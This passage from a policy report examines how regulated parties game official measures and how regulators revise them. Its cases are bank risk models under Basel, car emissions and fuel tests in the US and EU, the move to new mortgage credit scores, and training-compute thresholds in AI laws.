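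Begley and colleagues also compared banks just inside the yellow zone with banks just inside the green zone. A bank already in the yellow zone has less reason to avoid another exception, because it bears much of the burden of extra supervision. The yellow-zone banks had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as the green-zone banks. This evidence is weaker, because a bank with five exceptions may have a somewhat worse model than a bank with four, and a bad model tends to stay bad for a while.

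The Basel II rules, introduced in Germany in 2007, provided a test for ordinary loans. Under the rules' model-based approach, a bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year and must hold more capital when that estimate is higher. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used the rules' gradual introduction in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates affected capital for only some of its loans.

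Behn and colleagues compared two banks' estimates of the same firm's chance of default in the same year, when only one bank's estimate counted towards its capital requirement. A firm's chance of default does not depend on who lent to it, so the estimates should agree. The ones that counted were 22 to 29% lower. If the bank whose estimate did not count put a firm's chance of default at 0.50%, the other would typically report 0.36 to 0.39%. Behn and colleagues calculate that this reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%. Across all the loans under the new approach, using actual default rates would have added €34.7 billion, or 76%, to the requirement.

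The banks charged higher interest on these loans than on loans outside the new system, even though they reported lower risks for them. The people who set the interest rates seem to have known more about the risks than the capital model reflected. The understatement was also larger where banks had more to gain from it, for example in banks that were short of capital.

Banks' estimates for existing loans hardly changed when those loans moved to the new system. The errors were concentrated in loans made after the reform, much as in American subprime lending. Banks could leave a model unchanged and make more of the loans whose risk it understated, which a supervisor would miss by checking only whether the formula had been altered.

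### Why regulators kept the models, and how they limited them

Supporters of internal models reply that the alternative is also easy to exploit. The first Basel agreement required banks to hold €8 of capital for every €100 they lent to almost any company. Riskier firms pay more interest, so the rule rewarded banks for lending to them. A model that requires more capital for riskier loans removes that reward if banks estimate risk honestly. Behn and colleagues found some of this intended effect, since banks using internal models increased lending most to firms with low estimated risk. But the models understated risk most for those same firms, and the new loans were at least as risky as loans under the old approach.

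Daníelsson did not object to banks using models internally, where a skilled manager can fit one to a specific purpose, but for regulation he preferred crude capital ratios until the technology improved. The Basel Committee kept the models but changed the risk measure and limited how much banks could benefit from using them.

The change of measure addresses a flaw in VaR, which gives a loss that a bank will rarely exceed but not how large the losses beyond it could be. Consider a bank whose only position is insurance against an event that has a 1 in 200 chance of happening on any day and would cost the bank $100 million. On 99.5% of days the bank loses nothing, so its 99% VaR is zero, and would still be zero if the event cost $10 billion. Daníelsson showed that a bank could use options to lower its VaR in a similar way while increasing its possible losses.

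Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst days. The insurer loses $100 million on half of the worst 1% of days and nothing on the other half, so its expected shortfall is $50 million, and that figure rises in proportion to the payout. In May 2012 the Committee proposed to replace VaR with expected shortfall. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* (2012) reported that JPMorgan Chase restated the VaR of its chief investment office that month by going back to the previous year's method. The office's trading eventually cost the bank about $6.2 billion.

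In 2016 the Committee adopted expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 2.5% of days, which would be $20 million for the insurer. This measure is harder to check, as Daníelsson had warned, because testing an average of rare losses takes much more data than testing a count of exceptions. The Committee therefore still tests the models by counting VaR exceptions. US supervisors were still using the old penalty in 2025, when JPMorgan's multiplier rose after a run of exceptions, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. Bankers blamed market volatility caused by tariffs, but a count of exceptions cannot show whether they were right.

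In 2017 the Committee agreed to limit how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. The bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine that requirement, may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At 8%, its minimum capital is €5.8 billion instead of €4 billion.

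A bank already at the floor gains nothing by lowering its risk estimates further, which is an improvement. But it also gains nothing by making its loans safer unless the standard method reflects the difference, so part of the old problem with crude rules returns. Banks above the floor can still understate their requirements. A bank whose unbiased models would match the standard figure could understate its requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%, as in the German comparison, and still be well above the 72.5% floor.

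## How official tests are replaced: from the laboratory to the road

The Basel Committee left banks' models in place and set a minimum for their results. Car regulators and the regulator of the companies that buy American mortgages have more often tried to replace the failing measure. This has usually taken most of a decade, and finding a better measure was seldom the slowest part.

### Harder American tests and a new label

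In the Clean Air Act amendments of November 1990, Congress gave EPA 18 months to review its emissions test and bring it into line with current driving. EPA finished the rule in October 1996 and phased it in from the 2000 model year, so the first cars had to comply nearly ten years after the law passed. Some of that time went into the 1992 driving surveys. The new test for aggressive driving reaches 80 mph and accelerates at up to about 8.5 mph per second, compared with 57 mph and 3.3 mph per second in the old cycle. The new air conditioning test is run at 95°F.

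EPA changed its fuel economy labels much faster. Since the 1980s it had reduced laboratory results by 10% for city driving and 22% for highway driving, but by the early 2000s many drivers, especially of hybrids, complained that they could not match the label. Congress told EPA in 2005 to revise the method, and at the end of 2006 the agency issued a rule that applied from the 2008 model year. The new figures combine results from the two tests behind the old label, the two supplementary tests and a cold test at 20°F. Under this method the Toyota Prius's rating fell from 60 mpg in the city and 51 on the highway to 48 and 45. EPA also recalculated the ratings of older models so that buyers could compare them with new ones.

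The revision did not affect the legal fuel economy standard, for which the statute requires EPA to measure cars by its 1975 procedures or by ones that give comparable results. American cars therefore have two official figures, and the one used for the standard is typically about a quarter higher than the one on the label. Having two figures allowed EPA to correct what buyers saw without a fight over whether it was tightening the standard.

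### Europe's new laboratory test

European governments used a single CO2 figure for labels, taxes and manufacturers' targets. By 2017 real emissions exceeded that figure by about 40%. *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) gives this widening gap as the reason for replacing the NEDC laboratory test.

A United Nations forum on vehicle rules began designing the new test around 2009. Engineers derived its driving cycle from some 765,000 kilometres of recorded driving in several countries, and the forum adopted the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) in 2014. The cycle lasts 30 minutes and covers 23 kilometres, compared with 20 minutes and 11 kilometres for the old one. It reaches 131 kilometres per hour, and its speed changes constantly, as in traffic. The procedure also removed some of the latitude that manufacturers had used. For example,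 technicians must now correct the result if the battery loses charge during the test and take the weight of optional equipment into account. The EU required the test for new models from September 2017 and for nearly all new cars a year later.

At first the switch worked well. In an earlier ICCT paper based on German drivers' fuel logs, Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge (2024) found that among cars built in 2018, the gap was 7.7% for those with WLTP ratings and 32.7% for those with NEDC ratings. But by 2022 the WLTP gap had grown to 14.1%.

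### Testing on public roads

Even a realistic laboratory cycle is vulnerable to software that recognises it. Using portable instruments, the Commission's researchers had found that diesels emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. In 2011 the Commission set up a working group on road testing. The resulting Real Driving Emissions test became binding for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later.

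A driver takes the car into ordinary traffic for 90 to 120 minutes, divided roughly equally between town, country roads and motorway, with a portable analyser attached to the exhaust. The test has no published speed schedule that a programmer could store in the car's software. The rules do restrict temperature, altitude and driving style, so a manufacturer could still weaken the emission controls outside those conditions. Surveys that measure the exhaust of passing traffic have since found much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from earlier Euro 6 diesels.

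### How a conformity factor loosens a limit

On the road, a car may exceed the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, up to that limit multiplied by a conformity factor.

| New models from | Conformity factor | Permitted on the road (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

The main justification for a higher limit on the road is measurement error. Portable analysers drift and are less accurate than laboratory equipment. Suppose their readings scatter around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%. If the road limit were 80 milligrams, a car that truly emits 80 would fail half its tests, which would be unfair to its manufacturer. If the limit were multiplied by 1.43, the car would almost never fail.

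But the whole allowance favours the manufacturer. A car that truly emits 95 milligrams fails only if the analyser reads at least 20% too high, which happens about once in 44 tests. An engineer who knows this can aim for 95 instead of 80, so the allowance in effect loosens the limit. Regulators can shrink the allowance by buying better instruments or averaging several drives. The average of four drives varies half as much as a single drive, so a factor of 1.2 would protect the 80-milligram car from failing wrongly almost as well as 1.43 does now, while the 95-milligram car would fail about 40% of the time. Averaging does not correct an instrument that always reads high.

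Only part of the first factor, 2.1, allowed for measurement error. The Commission put the margin for the instruments at 0.5, and the rest gave manufacturers time to redesign their diesels. The Commission had proposed 1.6 and then 1.2, but in October 2015, a month after the Volkswagen scandal broke, representatives of the national governments chose 2.1 and then 1.5. The Commission later reduced the 1.5 to 1.43. A motion in the European Parliament to block the factors failed by 323 votes to 317.

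Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued the Commission over the conformity factors, and in December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled for them. It held that the Commission could write the test procedure but had in effect changed the 80 mg/km limit on nitrogen oxides, which Parliament and the governments had set in legislation. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In January 2022 the Court of Justice set the judgment aside because the rule did not directly concern the cities, which could still restrict traffic in their streets. The factors therefore stayed in force. The Court of Justice never decided whether the Commission had exceeded its powers, so it remains unclear how far an agency may go when it adjusts a test.

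### A fuel meter in every car

The road test covers pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. For fuel and CO2, the EU chose to check its laboratory figures against meters in the cars. Since 2021, every new car with an engine has carried a meter that records its fuel use and distance travelled. Manufacturers read the meters wirelessly or when a car comes in for service, and since 2023 inspectors have also read them at roadworthiness tests, if the owner agrees.

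The ICCT analysed about 7.8 million of these cars in June 2026. Díaz and colleagues found that the gap hardly changed for combustion cars, including ordinary hybrids, but rose steeply for plug-in hybrids.

| Year of registration | Gap, combustion and ordinary hybrid | Gap, plug-in hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

The one-point rise for combustion cars is weak evidence of a trend. Only 13% of the cars registered in 2023 had sent in data, and expensive models with wireless connections may be overrepresented. Logs kept by German drivers show a similar slight rise. Their figures are lower, at 11 to 12%, probably because the logs leave out most company cars.

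Between 2018 and 2023 the official average CO2 emissions of new cars fell by 28%, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by only 15%. Almost all of the real reduction came from sales of fully electric cars. Among cars with a combustion engine, the official average fell by 16% and the real one by 1%. Plug-in hybrids account for a good part of that difference, because their share of sales grew and their official figures were very low.

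The law requires the Commission to assess by 2026 whether it can use the meters to stop the gap from growing, with any correction starting in 2030. Suppose a manufacturer's cars have official emissions of 100 grams in the base year and emit 118 on the road. Later, the official figure is 90 and the road figure is 110, so the gap has grown from 18% to 22%. If the gap were still 18%, cars that emit 110 on the road would have an official figure of 93, so the regulator would count 93 towards the target instead of 90. Special preparation for the test would then bring the manufacturer little or no benefit.

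A carmaker could object that it does not control how its customers drive. Counting only the growth in the gap partly answers this, because a brand whose buyers have always driven fast would not be penalized for that. Manufacturers also build the meters and send in most of the data. In the first year, the Commission received usable data for only 7% of new cars, and most manufacturers had reported on fewer than 5% of theirs. From November 2026, new models must transmit the data wirelessly, which should leave less room for selective reporting. Díaz and colleagues argue that the data are already good enough to start the correction in 2027.

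### Guessing how often drivers plug in

A plug-in hybrid emits very little on the test while it runs down its battery and about as much as an ordinary car afterwards. To get one official figure, regulators need to know how much of its driving falls into each mode. They assume a share, called the utility factor, and calculate:

official CO2 = UF × (CO2 in battery mode) + (1 − UF) × (CO2 in engine mode)

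The utility factor rises with the car's range in battery mode. Plötz, Gnann and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory adjustments for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe*, a study for a German government research programme, set out the formula:

UF = 1 − exp[−(26.25u − 38.94u² − 631.05u³ + …)]

Here u is the range divided by a scaling value, and the sum has ten terms. The scaling value was 800 kilometres until 2024. With that value, a car with a range of 80 kilometres has a u of 0.1, the sum comes to 2.00, and exp(−2.00) is 0.135. The official calculation therefore counts 86.5% of the car's distance as driven in battery mode. If the car emits nothing in that mode and 150 grams per kilometre in the other, its official figure is 0.135 × 150, or about 20 grams per kilometre.

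Meters in roughly a million plug-in hybrids showed that their engines were off for only about a quarter of the distance. The Commission had already adopted a correction in 2023, which raises the scaling value in two steps. The table applies each value to the same car. Its last column gives Plötz and colleagues' calculation of how far the plug-in hybrids in the meter data would on average have exceeded their ratings under each rule.

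| Rule | Scaling value (km) | Assumed share in battery mode | Official CO2 (g/km) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2024 | 800 | 87% | 20 | over 300% |
| From 2025 | 2,200 | 59% | 62 | about 100% |
| Planned for 2027 | 4,260 | 38% | 93 | about 40% |
| Fitted to road data | about 7,200 | 25% | 113 | about 20% |

The share of driving in battery mode accounts for only part of the error. In the test, that mode lasts until the battery supplies, on net, less than 4% of the energy needed for a whole cycle. By then the engine may be supplying most of the energy. On the road, cars in battery mode still burned an average of 2.8 litres per 100 kilometres, or 64 grams of CO2 per kilometre. Plötz and colleagues conclude that even drivers who always charge their cars would not get much below this.

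The formula also helps explain why the gap grew so fast while the old scaling value applied. Raising the example car's range from 60 to 80 kilometres cuts its official figure from 30 grams to 20. If drivers charge no more often than before, emissions on the road hardly change, so the gap widens each year as batteries get bigger.

### The dispute over the second correction

In March 2026 the European associations of carmakers and parts suppliers, ACEA and CLEPA, asked the Commission's president to halt the second step. Their letter, *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026), stresses jobs and investment. It also points out that average electric range reached 78 kilometres in 2024, about 10 more than a year earlier, and that the share of electric driving ranges from about 15% in Romania to almost 50% in Scandinavia, where charging is easier. The associations conclude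 that governments should improve charging instead of penalising the technology.

The point about range is weak because the formula already gives a longer-range car a higher utility factor. When Plötz and colleagues looked only at long-range models, the data called for an even higher scaling value. The point about charging is fairer, since a manufacturer cannot install chargers in Romania. But the official figure should describe the driving that takes place, and even the Scandinavian share is below the 59% that the 2025 rule assumes for an 80-kilometre car. (Many cars now on the road have a shorter range, so the comparison is rough.)

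German carmakers had proposed other remedies, such as showing drivers their share of electric driving and making them charge at least every 500 kilometres. Plötz and colleagues estimate that the display would save at most 7 grams per kilometre and compulsory charging another 2 or 3. The real-world average is about 145.

On November 28, 2026, a day before the second step was due to apply to new models, the Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. The change would apply retroactively, according to Reuters' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026), and the Commission said the delay would reward longer ranges and give manufacturers time to invest. The Commission also wanted "to maintain continuity and consistency" in the calculation, as Potter reports in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions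 Rules Until 2030*. Jan Dornoff of the ICCT had warned that without the correction buyers would face higher fuel bills than advertised.

The Commission has begun consulting the member states through their Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, according to Business Quarter's *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes* (2026). *Good on Paper* (LeRaffl, 2026), a blogger's analysis of the proposal, gives December 8 as the date of the vote. The European Parliament can also object.

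Under the postponement, the example car's official figure would stay at 62 grams instead of rising to 93. If one in five of a manufacturer's cars is such a hybrid, its average would be about 6 grams lower than without the postponement. The fine is €95 per gram for every car sold, so a company that sells a million cars a year, and would otherwise miss its target by that much, would save about €590 million. Plötz and colleagues estimated with a model that cancelling the second step altogether would add 7 million tons of CO2 by 2045. The proposed postponement is shorter and covers fewer cars.

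The 80-kilometre condition is also a new notch. An otherwise identical car with a range of 79 kilometres would be rated at about 94 grams. Manufacturers with models just under 80 kilometres now have a strong reason to fit a slightly bigger battery, but much less reason to extend the range beyond that.

### Replacing a credit score

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, has been replacing a privately owned measure. For decades the two mortgage buyers required a credit score from one family of old models, now called Classic FICO. FHFA's *Credit Scores*, its public record of the change, begins with a request for comments in December 2017. Congress passed a law on the subject in 2018, and FHFA issued a rule on how to test new models in 2019. In October 2022 it approved two models, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, which comes from a company owned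 by the three national credit bureaus.

Both models use data on how a borrower's balances have changed over time, where the old one used a single snapshot, and both can take rent payments into account. FHFA says they predict default better. Yet if the current timetable holds, six years will have passed between their approval and full use. The switch was first planned for early 2024 but slipped after objections from the industry and members of Congress, according to HousingWire's *2025 Housing Market Forecast*. It was then planned for late 2025. In January 2025 FHFA withdrew that date without setting another, and in July it decided to let lenders choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 for the time being.

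VantageScore went first partly because its data were available. The mortgage buyers published its historical scores in July 2024 so that investors could see how it would have rated old loans. The same kind of data for FICO 10T appeared only in July 2026, after FICO agreed on terms with FHFA and the mortgage buyers. A regulator that relies on a commercial score needs the owner's consent to publish the evidence for a new version.

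*FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) reports that any approved lender has been allowed to use VantageScore 4.0 since September 9, 2026, and that 37% of applications in Fannie Mae's software for ordinary loans included a VantageScore 4.0 score that month. The first loans with FICO 10T scores are due in December 2027, and general use is due in September 2028. FHFA expects to retire Classic FICO but had not set a date as of October. *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* (Baynes, 2026) describes the whole change as tentatively set for 2028.

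Letting lenders choose a model for each loan creates a problem that the old system did not have. Once quotes an executive at a large lender who had seen borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, a difference that saved them thousands of dollars in fees. Other borrowers, often those with long credit histories, score lower on the new model. If two equally risky borrowers score 700 and 640 on one model and 640 and 700 on the other, a lender that picks the better score each time can sell both loans as 700s. Loans sold as 700s then default more often than they used to, even if both models are sound. FHFA requires lenders to use one model for all the borrowers on a loan, and on September 30 the mortgage buyers adjusted their fees to align them across the two models. These measures should reduce the gain from choosing, but they cannot remove it when the models disagree about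 a particular person.

### Who can change a measure

The table gives the dates of these revisions. A few of the later ones are still only plans.

| Revision | What prompted it | Who decided | Start | First use | Full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US supplementary emissions tests | Act of Congress | EPA | 1990 | 2000 models | 2004 models |
| US fuel economy labels | Drivers' complaints, then Act of Congress | EPA | 2005 | 2008 models | 2008 models |
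| WLTP | Widening fuel gap | UN forum, then Commission and governments | 2009 | 2017 | 2020 |
| Road test for nitrogen oxides | Road measurements of diesels | Commission and governments | 2011 | 2017 | 2019 |
| Plug-in hybrid utility factor | Road data | Commission and governments | 2023 | 2025 | Second step now proposed for 2030 |
| Mortgage credit score | FHFA review, then Act of Congress | FHFA, using two companies' models | 2017 | 2026 | 2028 (target) |

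Legislators succeeded in starting revisions but timed them badly, as EPA's missed 1992 deadline shows. They also permanently tied American fuel economy standards to the 1975 test procedures. An agency can act faster when it controls the whole measure, as EPA did with its labels. The European Commission can rewrite a test without new legislation, though only with the national governments, and the EU's AI Act gives it a similar power over the training compute threshold. An international body is slow to agree, but many countries then use its test. IIHS, which needs nobody's permission, was the quickest, and began rating the passenger's side a year after it reported the problem.

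Six cases are too few to show why some revisions take so much longer than others, but the number of other decisions that depend on the measure seems to matter more than the difficulty of the science. The label only informed buyers. FHFA had two approved models in 2022, and most of the work since then has been on software, fees and contracts.

### What a revision costs

After every revision, new figures are no longer directly comparable with old ones. WLTP figures for combustion cars were on average 21% higher than NEDC figures, so anyone comparing a 2022 car with a 2009 one has to divide the newer figure by 1.21, a correction that is accurate only on average. Governments that taxed cars by CO2 emissions had to redraw their tax bands or let taxes rise. Sinnock (2026) reports in *Securitized market stepping up preparations for new scores* that mortgage firms have been preparing comparisons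 of the new credit scores with Classic FICO, or interim policies to use until they have more data.

Manufacturers can manipulate the conversion between tests. The EU based each manufacturer's targets after 2020 on the ratio between its WLTP and NEDC figures in 2020, so a high WLTP figure that year would mean an easier target later. In 2018 the Commission found that manufacturers were declaring WLTP values about 4.5% higher on average than those they had measured, and up to 13% higher in some cases. The Commission responded by using the measured values.

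Manufacturers also have to retest their cars and sometimes redesign them, and a fixed date makes them all do it at once. Before the WLTP deadline of September 2018, dealers rushed to register old stock, and EU car registrations rose by 31% in August. Registrations fell by more than 23% in September, partly because some manufacturers had not got all their models approved in time.

Some of the pressure to delay a revision is therefore reasonable. MBA Newslink's *FHFA Updates Enterprise Credit Score Requirement Implementation* reports that the Mortgage Bankers Association, which wanted more time for the new credit scores, warned of the operational complexity. Lenders had a great deal of software to change. The case for delay is weaker when the revision only changes a constant in a formula, as with the utility factor, where carmakers stood to lose the benefit of the old number.

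From 2030, the Commission intends to update the utility factor regularly using the meter data. A fixed schedule would give manufacturers notice and fewer chances to argue about each change. But the Commission had also published the schedule for the 2027 step almost four years in advance.

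## Training compute as the threshold for AI rules

Lawmakers who began writing rules for advanced AI in 2023 had no official test of how dangerous a model was, so they used training compute, a measure that AI researchers already used in planning experiments. Training compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the United States set one at 10^26.

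### From scaling studies to law

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and recorded each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next word of a text. Over a very wide range of compute, each tenfold increase lowered the loss by about 11%. A developer could therefore train a few small models and estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it.

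Regulators also want information about a model before it exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for using compute for this purpose. Developers have to plan large training runs, so they know in advance roughly how much compute they will use. The figure is easy to calculate, and a company that rents out chips could check it without seeing the model. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold exempts small firms.

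Compute is only indirectly linked to the harm that worries lawmakers. More compute lowers loss, lower loss usually brings new abilities, and some abilities make serious misuse or accidents more likely. The link weakens at each step. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) cite data on 231 language models in which those trained with more compute tended to have lower loss. Compute predicts average scores across many tests less well, and it does not reliably predict performance on any particular task. They write that the link between abilities and risk remains poorly understood.

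### What the thresholds trigger

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 covered companies training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They had to notify the government, describe how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. For models trained on DNA or RNA data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no known model had passed 10^26 at the end of 2024. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

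The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the category of models with systemic risk. The company that puts the model on the market must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

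American states have since filled part of the gap that the order left. California's governor vetoed a first bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses similar definitions but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois has a similar law that also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

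### Two ways to count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods of estimating training compute and let the developer choose. The first works from the design of the model. For large language models of the usual kind,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers. D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes in training. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure calculates how to adjust it. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

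The second method works from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the chip's peak speed and U the average share of that peak it achieves. Another of the Commission's examples used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 50%, that makes about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a developer needs about 5.6 million chip-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP. The 100,000 H100s that the AI company xAI had installed by July 2024 could reach that total in a little over two days.

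The 50% utilisation in the second example is an assumption. Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language model training between 20 and 60%, which would change the result to between 2.6 and 7.9 × 10^23. A developer can check the actual figure in its logs, but an outsider has to guess. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both counts so that the regulator can see whether they agree.

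The Commission accepts any estimate of training compute that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%, so a company that reports 9 × 10^24 operations may have used 1.17 × 10^25. Like the conformity factors for diesel cars, this allowance helps companies close to the threshold. The allowance matters less for AI than for cars, because training compute at the frontier has grown four- to fivefold a year, and 30% is about two months' growth.

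### What belongs in the count

The AI Act refers to "cumulative" compute, and its preamble mentions pre-training (the long first stage on a very large body of data), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data are public. Compute used for safety testing and failed experiments does not count.

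The Commission counts every operation equally, whereas the chip export limits multiply speed by the number of bits in each operation. The Commission's approach seems reasonable because halving the bits lets a chip do about twice as many operations per second, and Erben and colleagues say a model trained that way is only marginally worse for the same number of operations.

A separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission's draft set it at 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Officials raised it tenfold after deciding that several of the small models they had used as examples were academic projects, which the law was not meant to cover. The test also depends on what the model can do. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold, but the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose if it can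 do nothing else.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler propose using a compute threshold to select models for closer examination, then choosing safeguards based on the results. They oppose basing safeguards on compute itself, which they call a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for risk.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a reply to California's veto, argues that without a compute threshold to filter models, a regulator concerned about dangerous abilities would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which only the largest companies could afford. Counting users would be simpler, but is impossible before release. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that when companies only have to register, the harm from a poor proxy is that some of them do unnecessary paperwork.

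This defence fits the American order better than the AI Act. European providers above the line must also evaluate their models and reduce risks, which costs much more than registering. The Act partly makes up for this by letting a provider contest its model's classification if it can show, for example with benchmark results, that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards have made the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. The Commission can also add dangerous models below the line to the category on the basis of their capabilities.

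In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) questions whether a model's risk changes at any particular amount of compute. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that thresholds overlook ways of improving a model without a bigger training run. At the time, Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, a company that sells AI models to businesses. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* draws on the essay to recommend thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting compute, and additional criteria.

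In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Dean Ball objects to the incentives that compute thresholds create. American banking law also applies stricter rules above a certain size, but banks generally want to grow. AI companies are already trying to cut compute because it is a cost, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so.

Heim and Koessler reply that a developer who uses the same methods with less compute gets a less capable model. Better methods weaken the link between a fixed threshold and a given ability, though Heim and Koessler expect this to happen gradually. Both sides have a point, because a regulator can use the threshold either to find models at the frontier, where new dangers are likely to appear first, or to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability. Better training methods undermine the second use much more than the first.

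### Stronger models from less training

A model trained with much less compute can score higher on tests of ability, as two open models from 2024 show. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's and about a third of the European threshold. In DeepSeek's own comparison, V3 scored 59% on graduate-level science questions and 90% on mathematics problems, while Llama scored 51% and 74%.

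DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1, so a regulator who had examined Llama would already have seen roughly that level of ability, which is the purpose of the threshold. The threshold would work less well if a leading company made its own next model stronger with less training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute used in AI models, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had done this with GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. Epoch attributed the drop to OpenAI putting more effort into the later stages of training. A threshold set between the two models' compute levels would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the stronger GPT-5.

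Reinforcement learning is the main training stage after pre-training. The model attempts many tasks, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, because everything after it usually took about 1% as much compute, and 14% at most. Soon afterwards DeepSeek devoted about 20% of the compute for its R1 model to later training, according to Erben and colleagues. The AI Act's cumulative count, which includes later training, has held up better than that advice. But a FLOP of reinforcement learning isn't necessarily equivalent to a FLOP of pre-training.

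Even very small amounts of compute can improve a model. In one case that Erben and colleagues examined, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to prefer better answers, which took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the original training. This raised the model's average score from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain is modest, but similar techniques can improve specific abilities much more.

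In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the teacher does not count towards the student's total, however large it was. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that it should count, unless the teacher was an open model from another developer. They point out that the direct costs DeepSeek reported for V3, less than $6 million, left out the cost of R1, the model from which, by their account, V3 had learned. A Commission official could reply that a company distilling somebody else's model often does not know how much compute went into it.

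### Computation after training

A model can also perform better if it does more work on each question, for instance by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and choosing one. None of this adds to training compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for how the two kinds of compute combine:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra computation at use

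If a tenfold increase in work per question improves performance about as much as a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that does 10,000 times as much work per question may perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP. Its training compute would be far below every threshold in force, even though it may perform like a model above all of them.

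But if an ordinary answer costs one cent to produce, one with this much extra work costs $100. Ord expected developers to use such large factors first on a few important tasks. The method helps much more with mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer, than with questions that people answer by intuition. Many techniques stop improving after a certain point, although by early 2025 OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times the compute of its smallest reasoning model.

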